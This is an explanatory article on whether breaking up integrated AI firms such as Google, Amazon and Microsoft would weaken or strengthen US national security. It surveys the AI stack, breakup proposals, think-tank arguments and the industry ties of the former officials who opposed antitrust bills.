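# Security and national-security objections to breaking up integrated AI firms

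## What an integrated AI firm is and what breaking one up would mean

An integrated AI firm is a company that owns two or more layers of AI production, such as the chips, the data centres that house them and the models that run on them. Google is the clearest example. Some legislators and competition advocates in the United States want to put these layers under different owners, chiefly because a company that rents computing power to its competitors has reason to favour itself. Opponents often argue that a breakup would harm national security because integrated firms guard their technology better, serve governments more dependably and give the United States its best chance against integrated Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Supporters of separation think integration is itself a security risk, because relying on a handful of companies makes any one failure or theft more damaging and leaves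 governments with few other suppliers.

Supporters and opponents of breaking up AI firms often argue about different things, because "breakup" can refer to measures with quite different effects and the aims grouped under "security" can conflict.

### The AI stack and who owns it

Together, the layers make up the AI stack. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the stack into three layers: infrastructure (advanced chips, data centres and the cloud platforms that rent out their computing power), foundation models (large models that customers can adapt to many tasks) and applications (the products that end users see). It helps to treat chips and cloud separately in the breakup dispute because they often have different owners. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, for example, sells to most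 of the big cloud companies.

Developers train a model on a cluster, a large group of connected AI chips. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of learned numbers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so much of the security argument concerns who can access them.

In late 2026 the main American firms stood as follows.

| Firm | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Models | Stakes in other labs |
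|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Own (TPU) | Own (Google Cloud) | Own (Gemini) | 13.7% of Anthropic |
| Amazon | Own (Trainium) | Own (Amazon Web Services) | Own (Nova) | 14.7% of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Own (Maia) | Own (Azure) | Own, plus other labs' | About 24% of OpenAI; a stake in Anthropic |
| OpenAI | First own chip (Jalapeño), plus other firms' | Largely rented | Own (GPT) | |
| Anthropic | Other firms' | Largely rented | Own (Claude) | |

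Google has done this the longest. It began work on its tensor processing units (TPUs) more than a decade ago to speed up its search engine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). For years it kept them mainly for its own data centres. TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* (2026) reports that Google now also sells them to selected outsiders, and that OpenAI, a direct competitor in models, has rented them since 2025 and plans to buy some.

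Amazon and Microsoft also own something at every level, but both have tied themselves closely to labs they do not control. The amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 listed Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon could reach 23.8% by converting all its notes. Anthropic's founders keep control of the company.

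Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Business with OpenAI brought in almost 11% of Microsoft's sales that quarter. Microsoft also uses a mix of in-house models and those of other developers, and it had a $3.2 billion quarterly gain on a stake in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). Microsoft may use OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, and a forced sale of its shares would not by itself end that right.

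OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, started with their own models and ran them on other companies' computers. OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft made Azure the only cloud it could use. OpenAI later needed more computing than Microsoft could supply, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, and made deals with other companies, including Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running models that it developed with Broadcom, and presented it as an extension of its "full-stack platform". Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* that OpenAI's own needs come first, though others might use the chip some day. By the definition above, OpenAI is becoming an integrated firm, though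 it does not have much of a cloud.

Anthropic is the least integrated of these firms. It has contracts for Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and the Nvidia chips in the Colossus cluster, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile on the investor site inter.capital. Amazon and Google, two of its main suppliers of computing, are also shareholders, and both sell models that compete with Claude.

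### Separation, breakup and firewall

A remedy is what a court or regulator orders after finding a breach of competition law. A legislature can impose the same kind of measure on a whole industry without any finding of wrongdoing. Either way, a firm structured like Google could face at least three different kinds of order.

Structural separation, also called vertical separation, puts different layers under different owners. The Google-like firm would have to divest (sell or spin off) either its cloud business or its model lab. A divested lab would become a customer, buying computing from its former sister company or from Amazon or Microsoft. It would have to negotiate a contract with a company that has separate shareholders, whereas before it could request computing from another department.

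A horizontal breakup splits a single layer of the firm into competing companies. For example, Google's cloud business would become two cloud companies, each with some of the data centres and some of the customers. The order would not have to cover the models, which could stay with one of the two.

A firewall does not change who owns what. Google would keep its chips, cloud and models, but its cloud staff would be forbidden to tell its model team what they learn about rival labs that rent from them. The order might also require Google to offer those rivals the same prices and the same priority for chips as its own lab. The company can keep a single security department. A firewall is hard to enforce, because someone outside the company has to find out whether its employees are obeying.

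These measures change the number of suppliers in different ways. **A vertical split leaves the number of cloud operators unchanged.** If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all had to give up their models, there would still be three large clouds, with the same data centres and customers. Splitting Google's cloud in two, a horizontal split, would make four. If the aim is for governments and companies to depend on more than a few clouds, the breakup has to be horizontal, unless there is reason to expect that a vertical split would draw new operators into the market. It may do so, since an independent lab could buy from more cloud operators than a lab owned by one of them, but the order alone would not add any operators.

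A vertical split can increase the number of custodians, meaning organisations whose staff or systems could reach the unencrypted weights. When Google runs Gemini in its own data centres, it is the only custodian. If the lab had a different owner and rented the same machines, the cloud company might become a second custodian, unless encryption kept its staff and systems from reaching the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent machines from separate cloud companies. A split also changes the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker could try to enter a system. The two companies need accounts, network links and support staff that work across the boundary between them, and each of these is a possible way in. But each company is also smaller and simpler than the original firm, which may reduce the attack surface. Which effect is larger depends on how the two companies build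 the connection between them.

### Proposals and rulings so far

The broadest American proposal is the National AI Charter Act, which Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, released on 1 October 2026. It would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). It would also prohibit cross-equity stakes, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need it from Congress itself. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) compares the idea with the separation of commercial from investment banking that Congress imposed after the crash of 1929. In answer to a question at an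 event on 1 December, Jayapal said that Amazon Web Services, whose parent company has its headquarters in her Seattle district, would have to divest either its cloud or its AI systems.

No one has yet introduced this framework as a bill. Its effect would depend heavily on definitions it does not give, including that of "AI company". Jayapal says she wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, which suggests that chips and cloud both count as infrastructure. On that reading, Google could keep its TPUs and its cloud together but would have to give up Gemini, and OpenAI might have to give up Jalapeño. The ban on cross-equity stakes would presumably also cover Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, even though those shares carry no votes.

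Sharma's proposal is narrower. Antitrust enforcers would use existing law to unwind the cloud companies' stakes in the labs, along with the related board ties and restrictive contracts. That would loosen Microsoft's hold on OpenAI but would not change Google's ownership of both a cloud and Gemini. Researchers at Vanderbilt University have proposed a separation aimed at cloud providers.

No court or competition authority has yet ordered an AI firm to separate its layers. The closest cases are two against Google over older businesses, search and advertising technology. Federal judges found in both that Google was an illegal monopolist, but neither judge broke it up (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

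Regulators are investigating companies higher and lower in the stack that are extending from one layer into another. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) lists a reported Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into Arm, which licenses processor designs and has begun to compete in data-centre chips. It also lists a Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Bologa quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through pricing or "preferential access to compute". This is the standard competition argument for separation, and it does not involve security.

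The present FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sees less to fix among model developers. In August 2026 he called competition between them "pretty ferocious" and placed the main risks in chips, power and construction (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). Congress may be more receptive from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are enough to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but they fall short of the 60 senators that most bills need and well short of the votes needed to override a veto.

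### What "security" means in the dispute

People on both sides use "security" to mean three things. The first is preventing a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group from copying model weights, chip designs or customers' data. The second is keeping services running, so that an army or a hospital that relies on a cloud or a model does not lose it because of a fault, an attack or a dispute with the supplier. The third is staying ahead of rival states, above all China, in what AI can do and in how widely other countries adopt it.

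A measure can improve one kind of security and weaken another. If a lab stores its model's weights with a second cloud company, the model stays available when the first one goes down, but a thief has two places to try to steal the weights. Publishing the weights might win users abroad for American models, but the weights would no longer be secret. Anyone who claims that a breakup would be "bad for security" therefore needs to say which kind.

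Writing for CNAS, Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease divide the subject differently, into preventing misuse of AI, making sure that systems behave as intended, and holding a geopolitical lead. Only the last matches the list above. They see risks in both monopoly and fragmentation, and do not say which is worse. In their view, a monopoly at any layer could become too big to fail and so reduce the government's leverage, while a fragmented market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

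*Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence* (Foster and Arnold, 2020), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest attempt to set out the questions that a breakup in particular would raise. It takes the Pentagon's perspective and offers a three-part framework, but leaves the answers to later research.

- **Innovation.** Would smaller companies invent less? Foster and Arnold expected a breakup to cut the data and perhaps the research budgets of the firms concerned, but found the research on company size and innovation contradictory. They also stressed how large the pieces would be. A spin-off with a quarter of the research budget of Alphabet, Google's parent, would still have been larger than 77 of the 100 companies that devoted the greatest share of their spending to research.
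- **Acquisition.** Would the Pentagon find it easier to buy what it needs? In 2016 defence contracts supplied less than 1% of revenue at Amazon and Microsoft and none at Google, so the Pentagon had little leverage over them. Smaller firms might specialise in defence work and listen more closely. They might also founder on a procurement process that rewards companies with the money and experience to get through it.
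- **Containment.** Would American advances leak to adversaries more easily? Small firms often cannot afford defences against state hackers. Very large ones can, but have more attack surface to defend. Foster and Arnold called this part of their analysis more provisional than the rest.

Containment corresponds to keeping secrets, and innovation to staying ahead. Acquisition is about whether the state can get the technology at all. The framework has no heading for keeping services running. Foster and Arnold come closest when they remark that firms that rely on contracts for data and computing could be more exposed to supply shocks. It was reasonable to give continuity less emphasis in 2020, since the Pentagon was still mostly trying to acquire AI and had less of it to lose.

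A bigger difficulty is that Foster and Arnold assumed, as an explicit simplification, that antitrust action produces smaller companies and a less concentrated industry. A horizontal breakup would do both, but the vertical separation Jayapal proposes would make the companies smaller and leave the cloud market as concentrated as before. Their points about company size, such as what a firm can spend on research or cybersecurity, still apply to a separated Google, but their points about an industry with more competitors mostly do not.

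## The case that a breakup would weaken national security

Most of the people who argue that breakups endanger national security first made the case to defend Big Tech (usually Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) against an antitrust campaign that gathered strength around 2019. They did not have AI firms in mind at the time. Much of the writing dates from 2021 and 2022, when Congress was considering a package of bills on the largest platforms. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped companies like Amazon from unduly favouring their own products over those of the merchants they host. The Open App Markets Act would have regulated Apple's and Google's app stores. Neither became law. In 2025 Google raised its own security objections with the Justice Department.

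The case consists of four arguments: that one owner can secure a whole system better than several can, that only very large firms can pay for strong security and advanced research, that governments need suppliers of that size, and that China gains when American firms lose. Only the first is about integration itself. The others are mainly about size and need extra premises to count against putting chips, cloud and models under different owners.

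### One owner can secure the whole system

In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, seven former officials published the *Open Letter from Former Defense, Intelligence, Homeland Security, and Cyber Officials*. They included James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, Leon Panetta, who had run both the Pentagon and the CIA, and Michael Rogers, a former head of the National Security Agency. They credited American technology companies with "integrated cyber defenses" and with quickly combining threat intelligence from different products, and said this had helped disrupt attacks from Russia and Belarus. On this view, a company that runs the device, the operating system and the app store can detect an attack in one and block it in the others.

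The signatories thought the bills' duty to give all business users equal access would let foreign adversaries into American hardware and software. They thought other provisions would make it harder for platforms to use built-in security tools to screen out malicious apps. In the full text, which the industry association TechNet published, they did not mention AI or data centres, and their complaint was more about forced access than about ownership.

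Applied to an integrated AI firm, the argument would go like this:

1. Someone who wants to steal model weights or sabotage a cluster can enter at any layer, for example through a chip's firmware, the data centre's staff, the cloud software or an account at the lab.
2. A defender who controls every layer can watch them all, and can change one layer to fix a weakness in another without negotiating.
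3. Separate companies share less about attacks and take longer to agree on repairs, because each has its own secrets, lawyers and customers.
4. The same layers are therefore safer under one owner.

The third step matters most, because common ownership adds little if separate companies can coordinate just as well through contracts and shared standards. The argument also depends on the empirical claim that firms owning the whole stack lose fewer secrets and suffer less sabotage than firms that rent part of it.

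Daniel Bob, a former congressional staff member, explicitly defended vertical integration in RealClearWorld's *U.S. Should Strengthen, Not Constrain, Its Most Integrated and Innovative Companies* (2025). Bob was concerned more with keeping production going than with secrecy. Bob argued that companies that coordinate several stages of production can see disruptions coming, and that they were among the first to resume output in recent supply crises. Bob also credited them with getting inventions into production quickly, as Ford, RCA and Bell Labs did a century ago. Bob counts AI among the technologies at stake, but the article's examples involve goods and services such as prescription drugs, broadband and clean energy.

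### Scale pays for security and research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made this argument most often. The argument starts from the fact that research is largely a fixed cost. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a company with more customers can spend more on research for the same cost per customer. This is an economy of scale. Using one piece of research in several products also creates economies of scope.

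ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (January 2025) says that the top five American technology companies spend over $150 billion a year on research and development, and that a breakup would "splinter" that capability. ITIF accepts that smaller firms might invest similar amounts in total, and might even produce more patents. But it thinks they would struggle to pool the money for the few very large projects that matter most to security, such as frontier AI models and Google's quantum computers.

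Aka (2025), in *Tip of the Iceberg*, a longer ITIF study, put the five companies' research spending at $227 billion in 2024, more than the federal government's non-defence research budget. According to Aka, a company with a very profitable main business can fund unprofitable projects for longer than ordinary investors, who want returns within five to ten years. Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon could bear these losses partly because its cloud business took in $62 billion in 2021, with operating margins above 30%. Alphabet's experimental division lost an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year on projects such as self-driving cars and internet balloons.

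ITIF also disputes the assumption that more competitors mean more innovation. In a letter to House leaders, ITIF (2022) cited economic research finding that the effect depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. Evenly matched firms innovate to get ahead. When one firm leads, more competition can reduce the reward for leading and therefore the incentive to invest. ITIF thought American industries might be closer to the second pattern, in which case having fewer firms could help innovation.

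The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the argument to AI in 2025. Developing advanced models takes enormous amounts of data, computing power and energy, so R Street considered being big "frequently necessary". The largest technology firms had committed to investing $320 billion in AI that year. R Street still wanted enforcers to correct particular violations, but not to act against firms because of their size.

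ITIF says much less about security spending than about research. In a 2022 letter, it warned that people who left the big platforms might move to smaller American companies "with fewer resources to devote to cybersecurity", and elsewhere it called many small firms "sitting ducks" for Chinese technology theft and predation. It gave no figures for how much large firms spend on security or how much protection that spending provides.

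This argument depends on the factual claim that the successor companies would be too small to pay for frontier research and strong defences, and that outside investors and customers would not make up the difference.

### Governments need suppliers of great size

The best-known example comes from *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (2019), in which Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described JEDI, a global cloud the Pentagon was then planning. It had to work on remote battlefields and under physical or cyber attack. The Pentagon found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft, whose combined market value was $1.9 trillion. Three defence secretaries, a federal judge and the Government Accountability Office had upheld the bidding process. Bateman linked the bidders' eligibility to their size, arguing that only companies with vast resources could have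 built worldwide networks of hardened data centres and undersea cables.

Bateman's other example was intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act compels American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents. Large platforms are especially useful for this because people all over the world, including hostile ones, use them. Bateman expected a breakup to make them less useful in two ways. Smaller American companies would lose foreign users to rivals such as Alibaba, which can ignore the act. Each company would also see only a small part of what a suspect does online, leaving intelligence agencies to put the parts together. This second argument partly defends integration, since it values having many services under one owner, but those services are consumer ones such as search and social media.

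*Beyond Economics*, published in 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, added classified and sensitive work to the argument. Thibault Denamiel, James Lewis, William Reinsch and two colleagues pointed to GovCloud, a version of Amazon's cloud built to the strict standards that security agencies need for sensitive data. ITIF's 2022 letter linked the same kind of infrastructure to military AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were then investing over $25 billion a quarter, much of it in more than 340 very large data centres. Aka adds that the Pentagon can adapt commercial technology that its own contracts would not have funded at the same scale or speed.

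By this argument, a breakup would weaken national security only if the work requires a company of roughly the present size and the resulting companies could not do it alone or in partnership. Splitting Amazon's cloud business into several companies might produce firms that could not qualify for a contract like JEDI. But separating Amazon's models from the rest of the company would leave the cloud, the data centres and GovCloud unchanged.

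Bateman did not oppose every breakup. The same article criticised social media companies for spreading terrorist and foreign propaganda, Google for opening a research centre in China, and Apple for censoring apps there. Bateman wanted courts to tailor any remedy to protect national security, federal authorities to stay in charge of the cases, and Congress to hear from security experts. *Beyond Economics* asked antitrust agencies to add a security factor to their analysis. Pearl (2026), in *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement*, wants the security effects assessed before the government commits to a case.

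### Weakening American firms helps Chinese ones

The argument about China appears in nearly all of this literature. Reinsch gave the most compact version in May 2024 in CSIS's *The Wrath of Khan*, a column about Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC. The column criticizes the idea of "creative destruction", associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which new firms drive progress by displacing tired old ones. Reinsch thought that supporters of breakups overlook three things. New firms take years to replace old ones, and China can take market share in the meantime. When Standard Oil and AT&T were broken up, the pieces competed with each other, but foreign rivals are ready to take the customers of a company broken up today. And the American companies in question are not tired, since they lead the world.

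Lewis gave a longer and more hedged version of this argument in CSIS's *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*. Lewis accepts that large technology firms behave anticompetitively, calls it essential to stop them from favouring their own products, and acknowledges good research showing that antitrust can increase innovation. But Lewis argues that the harm would come before the benefit, and that China might pull "irreversibly ahead" while American industry recovers. In the near term, Lewis wrote, "hurting Apple may help Huawei"; Reinsch repeated the line without the "may". Lewis thinks the United States could safely experiment with antitrust policy some years from now if China declines and the two countries avoid a clash.

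China subsidises its national champions, the large domestic firms that a state favours to compete with foreign rivals. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (May 2024) argues that the American government has too much debt to do the same, so private companies must pay for the research themselves. In 2021 the five largest American technology companies invested more in research than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined. ITIF also cites earlier antitrust cases that it thinks helped foreign companies. When the Justice Department made RCA, then the world's largest consumer electronics firm, license its patents for free, Japanese manufacturers benefited. R Street makes the same point about Xerox and Japanese copier makers.

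Former officials took this argument to Congress twice. In September 2021 twelve of them, including Panetta and the former director of national intelligence Dan Coats, wrote to House leaders about proposed antitrust bills. They objected that the bills covered American companies but not Huawei, Tencent, Baidu or Alibaba, and they asked for a congressional study first, according to The Hill's *Former national security officials warn antitrust bills could help China*. Project DISCO's *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021) quotes their warning that the bills might put sensitive American data and intellectual property "in the hands of Beijing".

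In June 2022 thirteen more people, including Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, and John Ratcliffe, another former director of national intelligence, wrote to Republican leaders. The main message of their letter, *Maintaining America's Technology Edge Over China* (2022), is that "weaker U.S. tech companies are a boon to China". They agreed that Big Tech had to reform but wanted narrower laws, along with restrictions or even bans on Chinese competitors.

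The industry has made much the same argument on its own behalf. *When You're In a Hole, Stop Digging* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that remedies that "fracture or constrain" these firms could let state-supported Chinese companies take the lead in AI, chips and quantum computing.

The argument depends on the factual claims that customers and talent lost by the American giants would go mostly to Chinese companies rather than other American ones, and that the United States could not win them back later. It also assumes that Beijing treats its largest firms better than Washington treats American ones. Denamiel and colleagues list Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent among the giants that China supports, but also mention that Chinese regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021)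 noted that the twelve officials had not acknowledged China's crackdown on its own technology companies.

### The former officials' ties to the industry

All twelve of the September 2021 signatories had worked with large technology companies or served at organisations that took their money, according to a Politico analysis quoted in Greenwald's *Former Intelligence Officials, Citing Russia, Say Big Tech Monopoly Power is Vital*. Seven held positions at Beacon Global Strategies, a public relations firm that had Google as a client, according to a person familiar with the matter. Frances Townsend, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, sat on an advisory board of American Edge, a group that Facebook funded and that opposed stronger antitrust laws. She was also a trustee of CSIS, which receives money from Apple and Google. CSIS disclosed that the Software and Information Industry Association,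 a trade group, supported *Beyond Economics*.

Panetta, Townsend and Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director, signed another letter in April 2022. Its only disclosure was a footnote about another signatory, former homeland security secretary Jeh Johnson, whose law firm represented technology companies with an interest in the bills. The footnote described the views as Johnson's own.

O'Brien denied having Big Tech clients in the Washington Examiner's *National security bigwigs split over bills targeting Amazon, Apple, and Google* (2022), and said the companies had real speech and antitrust problems. Two months later O'Brien signed the June letter. In *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, Fang (2024) found tax disclosures showing that CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500.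 Fang reported that the payments were under way when the letter went out, and the letter did not mention them. The firm did not respond to Fang's request for comment. O'Brien's denial may have been literally true, since a trade association is not a technology company, but it left out a connection that members of Congress would have wanted to know about.

The American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and four other advocacy groups accused the twelve officials of having "financial and other direct ties" to Big Tech. In a 2022 letter, ITIF defended the officials' arguments but did not address their alleged financial ties. ITIF argued that small firms are no more likely than large ones to put national security first, and that any American company that wants to sell in China has to court Beijing.

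The signatories' undisclosed interests are a good reason to give their signatures less weight, because the letters relied mainly on the signatories' experience and offered little evidence that a reader could check. Those interests do not make the arguments wrong. By contrast, two former homeland security secretaries, Tom Ridge and Janet Napolitano, supported the bills on security grounds, and Ridge called the opposing security claims "simply a pretext".

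### Defending size and defending integration

A company can be very large without being integrated, and a small company can be integrated. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives two examples of structural separation: keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. Neither measure limits how large a company can be within its own layer of the industry. An argument that national security requires large companies is therefore not enough, on its own, to count against either measure.

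| Argument | What its holders mostly defend | What it needs to defend common ownership of chips, cloud and models |
|---|---|---|
| One owner can secure the whole system | Integration, mainly of devices, software and app stores | Separate AI companies cannot coordinate their security as well by contract |
| Scale pays for security and research | Size | A lab loses money or technical help with its parent that it cannot get elsewhere |
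| Governments need very large suppliers | Size, especially of clouds | Agencies need the cloud and the model from the same company |
| Weakening American firms helps China | Size and market share | Common ownership gives Chinese firms an edge that American partnerships cannot match |

Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026, in testimony published by Brookings, that China is pursuing a "full-stack approach" to AI, from chips to applications. This is a national strategy, and both China and the United States could pursue it with a different company at each layer. It therefore doesn't show that competing with China requires integrated firms.

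The research argument comes closest to covering a vertical split. If Google had to sell Gemini, the cloud and advertising businesses would keep their profits and the lab could no longer draw on them. Aka also gives a technical reason for integration. Apple gained by designing processors for its own software and AI workloads, and a separated lab might get chips that suit its models less well. But some of ITIF's own examples of scale involve separate companies, such as the Stargate project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with money and computing from Microsoft, which did not own OpenAI.

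But Microsoft was an investor as well as a supplier, which gives opponents of separation a better argument than most of them have made. Under Jayapal's ban on cross-equity stakes, a lab forced to separate from its parent could still buy computing from a cloud company, but it could not pay with shares or accept the cloud company's investment. It would have to raise the money from customers and from investors who own no AI infrastructure.

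## The case that a breakup would strengthen national security

Supporters of breakups also worry about China, but they think the largest American technology companies weaken the United States' position. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, makes the fullest argument in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020). He was responding to executives such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who had warned that a breakup would help Chinese companies dominate.

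Sitaraman argues that dependence on the Chinese market exposes big companies to pressure from Beijing, that competition and public money produce more innovation than protected giants do, and that a government with few suppliers pays more and gets less. Sitaraman's examples come mostly from consumer technology and conventional weapons. The proposed remedies include undoing mergers, such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram, and separating platforms from the businesses that run on them. Separating a cloud from the models it hosts would be similar, but it is less clear that the security arguments for separation apply to clouds.

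### Leverage through the Chinese market

The argument about China has five steps:

1. Large American technology companies do business in China or want to.
2. Chinese companies have close ties to the state, and a doctrine of "civil-military fusion" requires them to share technology with the military. An American company that develops AI in China is therefore probably helping the Chinese military.
3. A company that depends on Chinese customers or factories has much to lose by displeasing Beijing. China has used trade as a weapon before. It blocked tourism to South Korea over a missile defence system, and imports from Norway after a dissident won the Nobel Peace Prize.
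4. Such a company may censor itself, even outside China, and may lobby Washington for policies that suit Beijing.
5. If a few companies dominate an industry, pressure on them affects most of it. If there are many, some will find other suppliers or stay out of China, and they will lobby for different things.

Only the last step of the argument is about company size. Sitaraman considers the opposite possibility, that monopoly profits might let a few giants ignore China while small companies with thin margins needed Chinese customers. Sitaraman replies that the giants have not ignored China, since they were already operating there and were "desperate to integrate further". This is a good answer to the idea that high profits make companies independent, but it does not show that smaller companies would stay away, because nobody had yet seen what the pieces of a broken-up giant would do.

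The reply also depends on what the companies were doing in 2020, some of which has since changed. Two later accounts are *Big Tech’s National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and *Don’t buy what Google is selling* (Haworth, 2025), a memo from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for a breakup of Google.

| Company | Sitaraman's example, January 2020 | Later record |
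|---|---|---|
| Google | An AI centre in Beijing, a possible cloud partnership with Tencent, and Dragonfly, a planned search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship | Dropped Dragonfly. In April 2025 it offered no search, app store or YouTube in China, but had an advertising business there and supplied Android for phones |
| Microsoft | Growing data centres, and a version of Windows for the Chinese government | Had also announced a joint AI project with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, by 2022 |
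| Amazon | The largest cloud service in China after Alibaba's | Still there in 2022, with at least five joint operations centres |
| Apple | Factories in China, and Chinese users' iCloud data and encryption keys stored there | Both still in place in 2022, when China supplied nearly a fifth of its revenue |
| Facebook (now Meta) | Kept out of China despite repeated attempts to enter | Had $18 billion in advertising revenue from China, according to Haworth |

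Google's Dragonfly project is the clearest example of a tie to China that ended. Google, the most integrated of the AI firms, had few consumer services left there for Beijing to threaten, while Amazon's and Apple's ties had lasted or deepened.

The concern about lobbying also applies to AI. Corrigan (2025), in the CSET report *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, notes that prominent AI firms have stayed deeply involved in China and that some have opposed American policies meant to hold back Chinese AI. A vertical split would do little to reduce Beijing's leverage over a firm's cloud business. If Amazon had to give up its models, its cloud business would still have just as much to lose in China. But the new model company would have no Chinese cloud business to protect, so Beijing could not influence it by threatening Amazon's.

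### Competition and public research money

Defenders of Big Tech say only very large companies can pay for the most expensive research. Sitaraman replies that companies in competitive markets have to innovate to survive, while protected ones can neglect or even suppress inventions. In the 1930s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs developed recording devices that could have worked as answering machines, but AT&T's management blocked the devices because it feared people would use the telephone less. Sitaraman also cites law professor Tim Wu's comparison of Japan's protected electronics firms with the American computer industry, which flourished while IBM was under antitrust scrutiny.

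Sitaraman's proposal combines competition with much more government spending on research, including basic science with no obvious commercial use and ideas that threaten existing businesses. The case for a breakup is therefore weaker if Congress orders one but does not provide the money. ITIF thinks the government is too deeply in debt to provide it.

Sitaraman answers the objection that AI is too expensive for smaller companies by arguing that the companies created by a breakup would still be rich. Facebook, for example, would have billions of users even without Instagram. He adds that the government could make the data AI needs available by creating a public data commons or requiring the largest companies to share theirs.

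These answers hold up less well today than the general argument. Data still matters, but Corrigan describes computing power as often one of the costliest parts of building AI systems, and a data commons doesn't supply chips. Meta spent about $27 billion on data centres in 2024. Unlike Facebook without Instagram, a model lab separated from its cloud would lose access to computing at cost and the cloud profits that help pay for its research. Corrigan, who presents separation as one option, sees that loss as part of the purpose, because independent labs have neither advantage and cannot compete on equal terms with labs that have them. Defenders of integration want to protect the same subsidy.

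Newer proposals try to fill the gap with public computing. Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) calls for both the sale of business lines that create conflicts of interest, "such as cloud", and government investment in computing for start-ups and researchers. Corrigan discusses a government-run cloud that would compete with private clouds, much as the US Postal Service competes with FedEx. Neither sets a budget, so it is hard to tell whether public computing could support a frontier lab or would mainly help smaller projects.

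### Dependence on a few suppliers

Sitaraman sees the American arms industry as a warning of what could happen in technology. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that 67% of 183 major weapons contracts had involved no competition, and that almost half had gone to a handful of companies. One contractor, L3, kept receiving lucrative contracts after admitting that it had knowingly supplied defective weapon sights. Sitaraman expects the Pentagon to become just as dependent on technology companies, and monopoly profits to absorb money that it could have spent on research.

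Only Amazon and Microsoft qualified for the JEDI contract. Bateman saw this as a reason to be careful with the two companies, while Sitaraman thinks the government should use antitrust policy to get more bidders.

The worry applies well to the cloud market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of it worldwide, and customers find it expensive to leave because the services work differently and providers charge fees for moving data out. But the arms industry became concentrated largely because competitors merged, so its history mainly supports blocking such mergers or a horizontal breakup. A vertical split would not add cloud providers, but it might still help a little. Corrigan points out that Microsoft and Google have made their own or their partners' models the default in their office software. An agency could more easily choose a different model if the software company had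 no stake in the default one.

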